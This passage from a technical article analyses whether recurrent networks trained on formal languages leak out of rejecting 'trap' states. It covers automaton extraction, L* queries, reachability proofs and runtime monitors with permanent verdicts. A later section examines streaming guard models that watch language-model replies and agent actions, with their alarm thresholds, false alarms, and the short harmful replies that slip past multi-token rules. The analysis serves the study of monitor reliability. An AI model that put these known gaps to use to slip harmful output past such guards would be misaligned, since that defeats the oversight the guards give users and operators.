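2. Feed it a continuation, one symbol at a time.
3. After every symbol, record whether the state is still in the region.
4. Go back to the stored state and try the next continuation.

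The leaky "no bb" network from the first section gives these results:

| Bad prefix | State after it | a's needed for a leak | Four-symbol continuations that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb | 0.203 | 1 | 9 of 16 |
| bbb | 0.043 | 3 | 3 of 16 |
| bbbb | 0.022 | 4 | 1 of 16 |

Each extra b pushes the state further down, so a tester who tried only "bbbb" might conclude that leaks are rare. Step 3 also matters because only seven of the nine continuations that leak after "bb" end with the network accepting. The other two, "aabb" and "abbb", take the state out of the region and then back in, so the final answer is correct.

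Trying every continuation soon takes too much computation, since three symbols form about 3.5 billion continuations of length 20. Repeating short words takes much less. A trap state loops on every word, so a sound network must stay in its rejecting region however often a word repeats. Three symbols form 120 words of one to four symbols, and repeating each of them for 1,000 symbols takes 120,000 steps per bad prefix. This would catch a leak that appears only at the sixth or the 26th repetition of a symbol. It can still miss a leak that needs an irregular continuation.

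A greedy search looks for continuations that lead from a rejecting state to acceptance. At each step, it chooses the symbol that brings the network closest to accepting. If the network has one unit and all its maps increase with the state s, this search is exact, because a higher state now can never lead to a lower one later. In larger networks, it is only a heuristic.

In "no bb", the network's answer alone shows whether it is in the rejecting region. In many other languages, a rejection may only mean that the string is unfinished, so the tester needs another signal, such as a dead-state neuron, or has to try endings that would complete a legal string. If the network accepts such an ending immediately after the bad prefix, it probably never detected the violation. If it rejects the usual endings at first but accepts them after a longer continuation, this suggests a leak.

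### Following every transition of a rounded network

If a network rounds its state after every step, it has finitely many states, and a search can follow all of them:

1. Put the start state on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and compute its next state for each symbol.
3. Record these transitions and add any new states to the list.
4. Stop when the list is empty.

Suppose the leaky network rounds its state to one decimal place. The search then finds four states:

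| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | legal |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | legal |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | illegal |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | illegal |

The leak is the transition from 0.2 to 1 on the symbol a.

The search behind the 1993 diagram ended each path at the trap. In this example, the same search would compute the rows for 1 and 0.6 but not the rows for the rejecting states. If the researcher then assumed that 0.2 loops back to itself, the result would be the exact three-state automaton for "no bb", and the mistake would not show because the search had skipped the only row that contains it. Sun and colleagues found their two leaking palindrome strings only when they examined the transitions out of the trap.

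In general, the search should also track the state of the language's own automaton, which shows whether the string so far is a bad prefix. There are 11 possible rounded values and three automaton states, so there are at most 33 pairs and 66 transitions. Checking the 66 transitions proves that this network has no leaks. Testing strings could prove the same thing, because a shortest path never visits the same pair twice and any possible leak therefore occurs on some string of at most 33 symbols, but there are about 17 billion strings up to that length.

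This argument fails for a network with a stack, because the stack can grow without limit, leaving infinitely many situations to check. A researcher can still test every combination of controller state, input symbol and stack reading. The trap is closed if no combination leads out of it. Even if the test finds a combination that does, the network may never reach it.

The result also applies only to the rounded network. In the table, state 0 is a true trap, so the rounded network rejects every continuation of "bbb", but the continuous network accepts "bbbaaa". Rounding removed that leak because it erased the small rise that each "a" produces.

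Tests of a continuous network cannot prove closure at any length, because some neuron will pass every test up to that length and leak later. In the neuron with a feedback weight of 8, if a symbol's push is slightly above the safe limit, the number of repetitions before the leak is roughly 5.3 divided by the square root of the excess. An excess of 0.0001 gives about 530 repetitions, and an excess of 0.000001 gives about 5,300.

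(Strictly speaking, a network on a digital computer also has finitely many states. One single-precision unit has about a billion possible values between 0 and 1, which a program could check one by one. Fifty such units have about 10⁴⁵⁰ combinations.)

### Extracting an automaton from a continuous network

Extraction handles infinitely many states by treating similar states as one. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) presents the standard early method, which divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals, so a network with N neurons has q^N cells. The search then runs as before, except that each cell counts as one state. The first network state to reach a cell represents the whole cell, and the search doesn't continue from other states that reach it later. Finally, a standard procedure merges equivalent cells to produce a minimal automaton.

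This shortcut can hide a leak even if the search does expand the trap. Take the slow neuron from the earlier section, for the language without x, where z has a push of 1.5. If the neuron starts at 1, an x brings it to 0.119, and four z's then take it through 0.176, 0.251 and 0.379 to 0.630. The neuron therefore wrongly accepts "xzzzz". Extraction gives these results:

| Intervals (q) | Extracted trap |
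|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | closed |
| 8 | leaks |
| 9 and 10 | closed |

With ten intervals, 0.119 and 0.176 fall into the same cell, so the search records a loop on z and goes no further. With eight, the four rejecting states fall into four different cells, and the search follows the climb to the end. A finer grid is therefore not always more reliable.

Omlin and Giles knew that different values of q can produce different automata. They recommend starting at q = 2 and taking the first automaton that classifies all the training strings correctly. For the slow neuron, this rule selects the automaton with the closed trap. No correctly labelled training set could change that, because the automaton describes the language exactly, although it misdescribes the network.

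An extracted automaton can classify strings differently from its network. Omlin and Giles trained 25 networks with eight state neurons on 1,000 strings from a random ten-state automaton. On random strings of 1,000 symbols, the networks misclassified 4.59 per cent on average, while the automata chosen by the rule misclassified only 0.02 per cent. The automata and the networks must therefore have disagreed on about one string in 22. Giles, Miller and colleagues report the same pattern in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Their networks all made errors on strings of up to 15 symbols, usually on less than 1 per cent of them, while the correct extracted automaton made none.

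Both groups wanted to recover an unknown language, so an automaton that corrected the network's mistakes was a success, but those mistakes are the evidence a person looking for leaks needs. Neither paper reports how many of the errors were leaks, although Omlin and Giles attribute the errors on long strings to an internal representation that becomes less stable as strings get longer. A tester who uses extraction should therefore compare the automaton with the network, not with the language, and include long continuations of bad prefixes.

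Grids also become impractical for larger networks. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried two intervals per dimension on networks whose layers had at least 50 units, which gives at least 2⁵⁰ cells. The search hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. Most strings of 1,000 symbols reached a missing transition.

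Clustering replaces the grid with groups of nearby states. A longer version of the study, *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples*, tested k-means clustering, which forms k groups around central points. The researchers collected the states that each network reached on 5,000 beginnings of training strings, tried seven values of k up to 31, and kept the best automaton. For GRUs trained on five-state languages, the automata agreed with the networks on at least 99 per cent of test strings. Agreement was only 85 per cent for the smallest LSTMs, which were trained on five-state languages over three symbols.

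Clustering has the same weakness as the grid if a cluster mixes states that stay in the rejecting region with states that are about to leave it. Clustering also depends on which strings supply the states. For example, if training stopped at each fatal symbol, the sample contains no states from further into the trap.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't fix the groups in advance. It uses L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton from a teacher through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string is legal. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is right, and if it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly. Here the teacher is the trained network, so "legal" means accepted by the network.

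L* keeps a table with a row for each prefix it has tried and a column for each suffix. Each cell holds the network's answer for the string formed by joining that prefix and suffix. L* treats prefixes with identical rows as the same state. Once every one-symbol extension of a listed state's prefix has the same row as a listed state, the table defines an automaton, which L* proposes.

For the slow neuron, this takes only seven membership queries: the empty string, x, y, z, xx, xy and xz. The neuron rejects the four strings that contain an x and accepts the others, so L* proposes a two-state automaton with a closed trap, the correct one for the language. Finding the leak now depends on the equivalence query. If the teacher finds the counterexample "xzzzz", L* adds the ending "zzzz" to its table. The neuron accepts "xzzzz" but rejects "xxzzzz", because a second x pushes the neuron's state lower,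 so x and xx now have different rows. The trap splits into two states, and the automaton begins to show the leak.

A network can answer membership queries directly, but nobody can ask it whether an automaton matches it on all strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer with a second, coarse automaton made by dividing the network's state space into regions:

1. Explore the coarse automaton and the L* automaton side by side.
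2. When they disagree, run the strings in question through the network.
3. If the L* automaton is wrong about one of them, return that string as a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, split the region that caused the disagreement and start again.
5. If the two automata agree everywhere, accept the L* automaton.

Every counterexample is real, because the network itself has classified the string. The weakness is step 5, because agreement between the two automata does not guarantee that either matches the network, as Weiss and colleagues state. For the slow neuron, a coarse automaton with one accepting and one rejecting region would also have a closed trap, so the method would stop without finding the leak.

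*Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples* shows that the method can easily stop too early. The method normally begins with an aggressive split of the state space and checks some random strings before accepting an automaton. Without these precautions, it accepted automata with about two states for five-state languages over three symbols, and they agreed with the networks on only about 64 per cent of strings. At that stage, the proposed automaton and the abstraction it is compared with both reflect only how the network treats very short strings. Random strings would probably expose a leak that needs four z's, but not one that needs a long unbroken run of them.

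Even so, the method found errors that ordinary testing had missed. Weiss and colleagues applied it to networks that classified all 20,000 to 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. One LSTM had learned simple email addresses. A GRU had learned flat lists such as "[S,N]", and another LSTM had learned strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order among letters. All three accepted illegal strings, but only some of those strings contain a bad prefix:

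| Network | Illegal string it accepted | Fatal symbol | Symbols after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| email addresses | 25.net | the dot, at the latest | 3 |
| email addresses | 5x.nem | the dot, at the latest | 3 |
| email addresses | 2hs.net | the dot, at the latest | 3 |
| lists | [[,] | the second "[" | 2 |
| lists | [S,N,[, | the second "[" | 4 |
| lists | [S,T,0,], | the "]" | 1 |
| digits in order | aca11 | none | – |

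The last two columns are original analysis. The dot is fatal in the email strings because it comes before any @ sign. The string "aca11" has no fatal symbol because adding "2345" would make it legal, so accepting it cannot involve a leak. The same is true of four of the eight illegal lists that the GRU accepted, including "[0,F", which needs only a closing bracket.

The remaining strings show that the networks have no reliable trap, but they don't show that a network entered a trap and then left it. The email network may have checked only for a plausible ending, so that the missing @ had no effect. Seeing it reject each prefix of "25.net" wouldn't show that it had entered a trap, since a sound network would also reject unfinished addresses. A tester would have to look at the internal state after the dot or compare the network's responses to several endings.

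The method found each of the email counterexamples in about 1.6 to 8 seconds. Random sampling found none in 400 seconds, apart from the legal address that the researchers had supplied at the start. However, extraction works worst on faulty networks. Extraction from the email network produced a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues report that when a network has failed to learn its language, the method typically finds several errors quickly, then builds a large automaton and doesn't finish. The counterexamples are still useful as proof of a fault and as new training data.

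In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), Muškardin used automata learning to derive models of recurrent networks trained on regular languages.

Whether L* can find a leak depends on how the teacher defines acceptance. Yellin and Weiss extracted automata from networks that predict the next symbol. They count a string as accepted only if the network gives a high enough probability to every symbol and to the end of the string, so a single improbable symbol makes the string illegal, whatever follows. This rule has the same effect as a trap-state monitor, so the teacher can't reveal a leak even if the network's own predictions return to normal after the error. Their diagrams also leave out sink reject states, so a reader can't tell from them whether the network itself has a closed trap.

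### Checking the property itself

Someone who cares only about bad prefixes can just check that the network accepts no string with a bad prefix, and doesn't need an automaton that matches the network in every respect. If the network answers after every symbol, this check also covers leaks that the network later reverses, because the network falsely accepts the shorter string that ends at the leak.

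Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020). In outline, property-directed learning works as follows:

1. Let L* propose an automaton.
2. Search that automaton for an accepted string that has a bad prefix.
3. If there is one, run it through the network. If the network accepts it too, the search has found a false acceptance. If not, the string is a counterexample that improves the automaton.
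4. If there is none, sample strings to test whether the network accepts anything that the automaton rejects.

Step 2 is exact and fast because the automaton is finite. Step 4 gives a statistical guarantee. If a network falsely accepts a share ε of the strings from some source, the chance that n independent samples include none of those strings is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A tester who sees no errors in about 4,600 samples can therefore say with 99 per cent confidence that the share is below 0.1 per cent. Mayr and Yovine (2018) analysed random sampling as a substitute for equivalence queries in similar terms.

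The guarantee holds only for strings from the same source as the samples. A tester using random strings of length 100 needs about 2,800 samples for a 99 per cent chance of catching the recogniser that forgets a "bb" after 30 further symbols without another one. If the strings instead begin with "bb" and continue legally for 98 symbols, the first sample is enough. Sampling cannot prove that a region is closed, because no number of samples can reduce the possible share of errors to zero.

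A proof has to work with sets of states instead of single strings. Reachability analysis does this by computing a set that is certain to contain every state the network can reach:

1. Start with an interval that contains every state the network can be in just after a fatal symbol.
2. Apply each symbol's map to the whole interval.
3. If all the results lie inside the interval and it contains no accepting state, the interval is a closed rejecting region.
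4. If some results lie outside, enlarge the interval to include them and repeat.
5. If the interval grows to include an accepting state, stop without a proof.

In the sound "no bb" network from the first section, the second b of the first "bb" brings the state to at most 0.0225, whatever legal string comes before it, so the starting interval can be 0 to 0.0225. The symbol a maps this interval to values between 0.00004 and 0.00012, and b maps it to values between 0.00004 and 0.00006. Both ranges lie inside the starting interval, so the first round completes the proof for continuations of every length. In the leaky network, the corresponding interval extends to 0.204, and one a takes its upper end to 0.98, so the proof fails.

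In a network with many units, the set becomes a box with one interval per unit. To find the highest possible value of a unit, the analysis takes the upper end of every interval that feeds it with a positive weight and the lower end of every interval that feeds it with a negative one. This takes little more work than running the network for one step. The resulting bounds are safe but often too wide, because they include combinations of values that never occur together. A failed proof therefore suggests only a possible leak, and the tester still has to find a string that leaks. Splitting the box into smaller ones gives tighter bounds, but halving every interval in a network with 50 units produces 2⁵⁰ boxes. LSTMs are harder to analyze because their memory cells have no fixed upper or lower limit.

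The proof also requires that every fatal symbol lead into the starting box. In the example, 0.0225 is a true upper limit because every legal string leaves the network in one of two very small ranges of states, which is easy to verify by hand. A larger network requires a second reachability analysis over the legal beginnings of strings. Without it, the proof shows that the network can't leave the region, but not that it always enters it.

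## What does stopping at the first rejection guarantee, and what does it cost?

A trap-state monitor closes the trap completely, but it also makes every mistaken entry into the trap permanent. Both effects come from a single bit of memory outside the network. Let s_t be the value of the trap neuron after t symbols, with low values standing for the trap, as in the 1993 network, and let θ be a threshold. The monitor's bit m starts at 1, and after each symbol

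m_t = 1 if m_(t−1) = 1 and s_t > θ, and m_t = 0 otherwise.

The monitored network accepts a string only if the bit is still 1 at the end and the network passes its usual acceptance test.

Once the bit is 0, the first condition fails at every later step, whatever the trap neuron does. The network and the bit together form a larger system, in which the states with the bit at 0 form a closed rejecting region. This holds for any weights and any string length.

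The leaky "no bb" network from the first section shows how much this can achieve. Before the first "bb", its state never falls below 0.598, and the second b takes it to 0.204 or lower. With a threshold of 0.4, the bit therefore turns to 0 exactly at the first "bb" and never on a legal string. The network that wrongly accepted "bba" becomes an exact recogniser at every length, although none of its weights has changed. (The figures for one-unit networks and the error rates worked out below are original arithmetic.)

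The monitor also shortens the proof that a network has no leaks. A tester only has to show that the network enters the rejecting region at every fatal symbol and never earlier, and no longer has to show that the region is closed.

### What the monitor leaves open

The bit can record a rejection only if the trap neuron registers it. If the neuron stays high at a fatal symbol, the monitor does nothing, and the network may go on to accept the string. This may have happened with "abcbbbcbb", the one false acceptance recorded in 1993.

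A false trap is the opposite error, in which a legal string enters the rejecting region by mistake. In an unmonitored network, the string may still get out through the same kind of transition that lets illegal strings escape. The monitor prevents this recovery, so one bad reading is enough to reject the string.

The monitor also does not catch strings that are illegal only because they end too early. For example, on "abcb" the trap neuron should stay high and the bit at 1, so something else has to reject the string if it ends there. In the 1993 monitored test, the check for an empty stack did this.

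Making every rejection final works only for some languages. In the language of strings with an even number of b's, a monitor that treated the rejection of "b" as final would also reject "bb", which is legal. Of the 512 legal strings of length ten, it would accept only the one with no b's. For the palindromes, such a monitor would accept only "c", because every other legal string begins with an a or a b, which is illegal by itself.

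A monitor that stops at the first rejection accepts a string only if all its prefixes are legal too. This is correct for "no bb", because removing symbols from the end of a legal string never creates a violation. For languages where a legal string can have an illegal prefix, the monitor needs a signal for permanent violations that is separate from the network's ordinary output, which is why the 1993 network had to learn its trap neuron from a dead-state hint.

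### When a verdict can be final

The same distinction appears in computer security. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program. He found that whether a run breaks such a rule must depend on that run alone. If the beginning of a run breaks the rule, every continuation must break it too, because the program might stop before reaching the steps that would make the run acceptable. Every violation must also show up after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, and every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix.

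Schneider describes the monitors as security automata. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no arrow for sending a message. If the program tries to send one in that state, the automaton can't move and the monitor stops the program. The missing arrow has the same effect as a trap state, as in the coffee machine. Formally, the automaton keeps a set of possible current states and rejects when that set is empty. An empty set has no successors, so it stays empty.

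"No bb" is a safety property, but the palindrome language isn't, because the illegal string "a" can be extended to the legal string "aca". However, the set of strings that can still be completed into palindromes is a safety property, because once a string drops out of that set, no continuation can bring it back. A recogniser can therefore use a monitor to check whether the string can still be completed, and a test at the end to check whether it is complete. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) notes that when a monitor can observe the end of a finite sequence, it can monitor every property.

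Without that final test, a monitor can never reach a verdict on some rules. In Bollig's notes *Runtime Verification* (2026), a monitor outputs true, false or "?" for undecided. The notes deal with infinite sequences, and one example is the rule that an event must happen infinitely often. No finite beginning can settle this, so the monitor outputs "?" forever. "An even number of b's" has the same problem on finite strings if the monitor doesn't know when the string will end. Safety properties avoid this problem because any beginning that isn't already bad either can still become bad or can no longer go wrong.

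A monitor can catch some violations of a property that isn't a safety property. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a property "bad monitorable" if it has at least one bad prefix or excludes nothing. The language "never bb, and ends in a" is bad monitorable but isn't a safety property.

An exact monitor's verdicts are permanent by definition. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) restates the standard rule, due to Bauer and colleagues, that the monitor outputs "false" when the automaton reaches a trap state. Bollig shows that no continuation can change such a verdict.

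The bit beside a neural network is permanent for a different reason, which is that its update rule never changes a 0 back to 1. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) uses a rule of this kind for monitors that also track time, and proves that these monitors never change a verdict once they reach it. Such a rule makes a verdict permanent whether or not it is correct. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* calls irrevocable verdicts the usual assumption in the field, though some researchers also study monitors that can withdraw a verdict.

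Under Schneider's conditions for a trustworthy monitor, the program must not be able to alter the monitor's state, and the monitor's input must correspond to what the program really does. The monitor of Sun and colleagues can easily meet the first condition, because the bit sits outside the network and no weight affects how it is stored. A network-based monitor is weak on the second condition, because the bit depends on the trap neuron and not on the string itself, so it is only as accurate as that neuron.

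### How errors add up

The longer a string continues after a violation, the more likely a network is to stop rejecting it. Suppose that a network registers every violation, but has a 0.01 chance of leaking out of its trap after each further symbol, independently of earlier symbols. After 100 further symbols, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of violations have stayed trapped throughout. A monitor that stops at the first rejection raises this to 100 per cent.

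Suppose also that each symbol of a legal string has a 0.001 chance of causing a false trap. A monitor then rejects 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent, of legal strings of length 100, and 63 per cent of those of length 1,000. An unmonitored network rejects fewer of these strings because it also leaks out of false traps.

To compare the two fully, we assume that a leak always returns the network to normal operation, after which it can enter a false trap again. In the next table, "length" means the number of symbols after the violation for illegal strings and the total number of symbols for legal strings.

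| Length | Illegal strings accepted, no monitor | Illegal strings accepted, monitor | Legal strings rejected, no monitor | Legal strings rejected, monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 0% | 6% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 63% |

(The first figure is 61 and not 63 per cent because a few illegal strings that leaked have fallen back into the trap by accident.)

If all errors matter equally, the monitor reduces the total number of errors on strings of length 100 if more than about 5 per cent of the strings are illegal. At length 1,000, more than about 37 per cent must be illegal. To keep false rejections to 1 per cent at that length, the chance of a false trap would have to be about one in 100,000 per symbol.

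The zeros in the table depend on the network registering every violation. If it misses one, the monitor can't catch the illegal string unless a later error or a second violation happens to trigger a rejection.

Independence is also a strong assumption. A network without random noise always does the same thing on the same string, and its errors tend to occur on particular transitions. The leaky "no bb" network leaks on every "bba", but with a threshold of 0.4 it never enters a false trap on strings of any length. Monitors with the same average rate of false alarms can also reject very different fractions of legal strings. If one legal string in a thousand raised an alarm at every symbol and the others never did, the rate would still be 0.001 per symbol, but the monitor would reject only 0.1 per cent of legal strings, however long they were.

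### Thresholds and repeated alarms

The threshold determines which of the two errors the monitor makes. The leaky "no bb" network gives three different results:

| Threshold | First alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | not on "bb", but on "bbb" | still accepts "bba" |
| 0.4 | at the second b of the first "bb" | exact at every length |
| 0.7 | at the first b | rejects every string that contains a b |

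Any threshold from 0.21 to 0.59 works, because no state falls in that range before the first alarm. The gap is even wider in the four traces that Sun and colleagues print for the continuous palindrome network, where the last neuron is at 0.958 or above until the first fatal symbol and at 0.026 or below just after it. The exact threshold would hardly matter on these strings, but four strings can't show that the gap exists everywhere.

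When the readings overlap, no threshold separates them, and a designer may instead require several alarms in a row. Under the independence assumption, with a false-alarm chance of 0.001 per symbol, only about 0.1 per cent of legal strings of length 1,000 raise two alarms in a row, compared with 63 per cent that raise at least one. However, 1 per cent of violations get through before the second alarm.

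Real leaks can be much faster than that. On "acabc", the network left its trap after a single symbol, so a monitor that waited for a second alarm would never reject this string. It would also miss the leak on "bba". Requiring repeated alarms therefore weakens the monitor against fast leaks. A violation at the last symbol can raise only one alarm, so it needs a separate check at the end. False alarms may also come in runs, since neighbouring steps often have similar states. Requiring a second alarm would then filter out fewer of them than calculated.

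### Permanent verdicts in recent guard models

The same choice arises with guard models, which are neural networks that read a language model's reply as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so that an application can stop the reply if it becomes harmful. A harmful passage acts like a bad prefix, because nothing written after it makes the reply safe.

The streaming guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags a reply only after two unsafe tokens in a row, to prevent spurious alarms. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) adopts the same rule for its own guard. The English guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) can also raise an alarm after a single token. It gives each token a probability that the reply is unsafe, and raises an alarm if one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. After an alarm, the verdict stays "unsafe".

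They included the single-token condition because a rule that needs a long run of tokens can't flag a very short harmful reply. Such replies are rare in most test sets, so overall scores don't reveal this weakness. Their version for 17 languages, however, needs three tokens in a row, so, as they acknowledge, it can't flag a harmful reply of one or two tokens.

Unlike the 1993 network, the English guard trains on steps inside the rejecting region, because every token from the first harmful one onwards is labelled "unsafe". Lenin and colleagues still make the verdict permanent. Their benchmark scores don't show how often the probability of "unsafe" falls again after an alarm, so they don't measure how much the permanent verdict helps.

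Both kinds of error were still common in testing. On 12,347 test replies, the English guard flagged 14.3 per cent of the safe ones and missed 19.5 per cent of the unsafe ones. These are the developers' own figures and may overstate the guard's accuracy, because the developers chose the thresholds on the same tests and used errors on those tests to design new training examples.

A correct final verdict can come from a false trap, as tests of an earlier version of the guard show. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9 per cent of pairs and flagged both in 45.8 per cent. On the harmful replies, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. When an alarm came that early, the reply could still have turned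 out safe, even though the final verdict was correct.

The cause was that training had hardly covered the step that mattered, which is also one likely cause of the 1993 leaks. About 98 per cent of the unsafe training replies were harmful from their first token, so the guard had few examples of a reply changing from safe to unsafe and could do well by classifying the prompt alone. Further training on matched pairs of replies reduced the problem.

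*NExT-Guard* (2026) reports early alarms in other guards as well. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies, and two guards trained on token labels tended to step in before it. One was a Qwen3Guard model, from the family whose designers introduced the two-token rule. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but it suggests that some false alarms last so long that requiring a short run of alarms would not remove them. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes such over-blocking to guards having to judge each token without seeing what follows.

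To measure how often a monitor wrongly stops safe replies, a test has to count alarms at every point in a reply. *SentGuard* (2026) runs the guard after each sentence of a safe reply, on all the text so far, and counts the whole reply as an error if any of these checks triggers an alarm. A guard with a low error rate on complete replies could still do badly on this test.

### An exact rule beside the network

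The three-state automaton already recognises "no bb" without error, so that task doesn't need a network. An exact monitor is useful when a designer knows some of a language's rules but not all of them. The monitor reads the string directly and keeps its own state, so the network's leaks can't affect it.

*PrefixGuard* (2026) combines the two approaches for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. It learns an automaton from records of agents' actions and also runs monitors for written rules. In one example, three histories led to the same learned state, but the rule's monitor distinguished them and identified one as a violation. The learned state had lost the difference that mattered to the rule, as the 1993 network's state did after "acabc". The learned automaton can also join transitions into paths that never occurred in training, so *PrefixGuard* checks each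 reported violation against the original record.

A partial rule would have been remarkably effective in the 1993 experiment. A palindrome in that language contains exactly one c, so a second c is always fatal. An automaton with three states can enforce this: no c yet, one c, and a trap. All four illegal strings that raised doubts about the network's trap contain a second c:

| String | What the network did | Position of the second c |
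|---|---|---|
| acabc | left the trap, but rejected the string | 5 |
| abcbbbcbb | accepted the string | 7 |
| bbcbabacabab | left the trap after rounding | 8 |
| aaacabbcb | left the trap after rounding | 8 |

The three-state automaton would have rejected all of them permanently. That includes "abcbbbcbb", whether the network leaked on it or never registered the violation at all. The rule would also have settled 24,404 of the 29,523 strings in the first test, or 83 per cent, with no risk of a false trap. (These counts are original analysis of the published strings.)

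The rule misses mismatches such as "abca", which contains only one c. An exact monitor for those would need a stack. Schneider points out that monitors running side by side enforce all their rules together, so the three-state automaton could run alongside the monitor on the trap neuron, and either could reject the string. The automaton would add no false rejections, and only the trap neuron would guard against violations that the simple rule can't detect.

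## Can training or design close the rejecting region?

Training can teach a network to hold a rejection for a million symbols, but it doesn't guarantee that the rejecting region is closed. A design that restricts the network to a finite number of states stops its state from drifting, but a wrong transition may still lead out of the trap. To be certain that the trap is closed, someone has to check its transitions or fix them in advance.

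| Remedy | What it changes | Effect on the trap |
|---|---|---|
| training past the fatal symbol | the steps that the network practises | corrects the exits that training strings use |
| retraining on errors | the training strings | corrects the exits that a search has found |
| noise during training | how firmly the network holds each state | makes the trap more stable if its transitions are right |
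| finite states or a digital stack | the states the network can be in | stops drift, but leaves wrong transitions |
| fixed trap transitions | the transitions themselves | closes the trap, and makes false traps permanent |

(Calculations for one-unit networks and hypothetical examples in this section are original arithmetic.)

### Training past the fatal symbol

Sun and colleagues stopped reading each bad prefix at its fatal symbol. The obvious alternative is to keep reading, with "illegal" as the target after every further symbol, so that the network is also trained on steps that start in the trap.

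These targets also avoid the fading correction that makes end labels so weak. On "bbaa", the leaky "no bb" network from the first section leaks at the first a, and almost no correction from the end label reaches that step. A target at the first a acts on the leak directly. The network's output there is 0.98 and should be 0, so with cross-entropy error the gradient at the unit's input is also 0.98, whatever symbols follow. With the squared error used in 1993, the gradient is only 0.015, but that is still far more than the end label provides.

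The string "abba" shows how the possible training targets differ:

| Training method | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label at the end | none | none | none | illegal |
| dead-state hint, then stop | none | none | trap | not read |
| whole-string label at every symbol | illegal | illegal | illegal | illegal |
| correct label for every prefix | legal | legal | illegal | illegal |

In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) used the method in the last row. They trained small recurrent networks on nine regular languages, six of which have a trap state. A $ marked the start of each new string, and the network had to classify the string so far after every symbol.

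One of the languages, Tomita 3, forbids an odd number of consecutive b's after an odd number of consecutive a's. A printed training example contains the string "abaababbaabbaba", which begins with "ab". This prefix is illegal, but another b would make it legal. The next symbol is an a, after which no continuation can make the string legal, so the target remains "illegal" for the remaining twelve symbols, until the next marker.

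The training strings had at most 100 symbols. For the long test, Oliva and Lago-Fernández used strings of a million symbols, with a single marker at the start, and scored the network's answer after each symbol. This is an unusually good test for leaks. If a's and b's are equally likely, the first fatal error in a random Tomita 3 string comes after 11 symbols on average, and practically every string contains one within a few hundred symbols. From then on the only correct answer is "illegal", so even a brief leak is scored as a wrong answer.

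An LSTM failed this test when its accuracy on Tomita 3 began to fall at around 300,000 symbols, a length at which any error must be a false acceptance. Since the LSTM had answered correctly up to then, it must have left its rejecting region. This is direct evidence of a leak in a later network, although Oliva and Lago-Fernández don't discuss the result in these terms.

If the LSTM trained on the same targets, as the comparison implies, training past the fatal symbol is not enough to close the region. One possible reason is that strings of 100 symbols are too short to reveal very slow forgetting. A memory cell that loses 0.001 per cent of its value at each symbol keeps 99.9 per cent after 100 symbols, but only 5 per cent after 300,000.

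Neither experiment shows how much the extra training steps help. Sun and colleagues didn't train a network past the trap, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández didn't train one that stopped there. A fair comparison would use the same network, strings and number of weight updates, and change only whether training continues past the trap.

Labelling every prefix correctly also requires knowing whether each one is legal, which usually means already having an exact recogniser. A designer who has one could run it alongside the network or in place of it.

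Mali, Ororbia and Giles (2019), in *The Neural State Pushdown Automata*, used a method that needs only one label for each whole string. They copied that label to every symbol, because a single label at the end provides little training signal. For the illegal string "abba", this wrongly labels even the first a as illegal. Other training strings that begin with a are legal, so the targets conflict. The best the network can do is output the share of legal strings among all training strings with the same beginning.

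If every prefix of a training string is given the whole string's label, the network's best output after a prefix is the share of training strings with that prefix that are legal. After a bad prefix, this share is exactly zero because no continuation is legal. Copied labels can therefore teach a network where the trap begins, even though nobody has marked the symbol that made the string illegal. Prefixes that can still be completed legally, but rarely are in the training data, are harder to handle. If only one in a hundred training strings with a certain prefix is legal, the best output is 0.01, which is hard to tell from a trap. A monitor that treated such an output as final would create a false trap, rejecting strings that could still become legal.

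### Retraining on errors

Sun and colleagues trained a network on the language 1ⁿ0ⁿ, repeatedly adding its errors to the training set. It made eight errors on strings of up to nine symbols after the first round, but after five rounds it correctly classified all 2,097,150 strings of up to twenty symbols and 20 random strings of up to 160 symbols.

Half of those two million strings begin with 0, which is fatal in this language. The test therefore included every continuation of that bad prefix up to 19 symbols long, more than a million strings in all, and the network rejected every one. For leaks, this is a better check than the palindrome test, in which the monitor ended each run at the trap. (It would be less impressive if a pop from an empty stack also ended a test run, as it did in training. Sun and colleagues don't say.)

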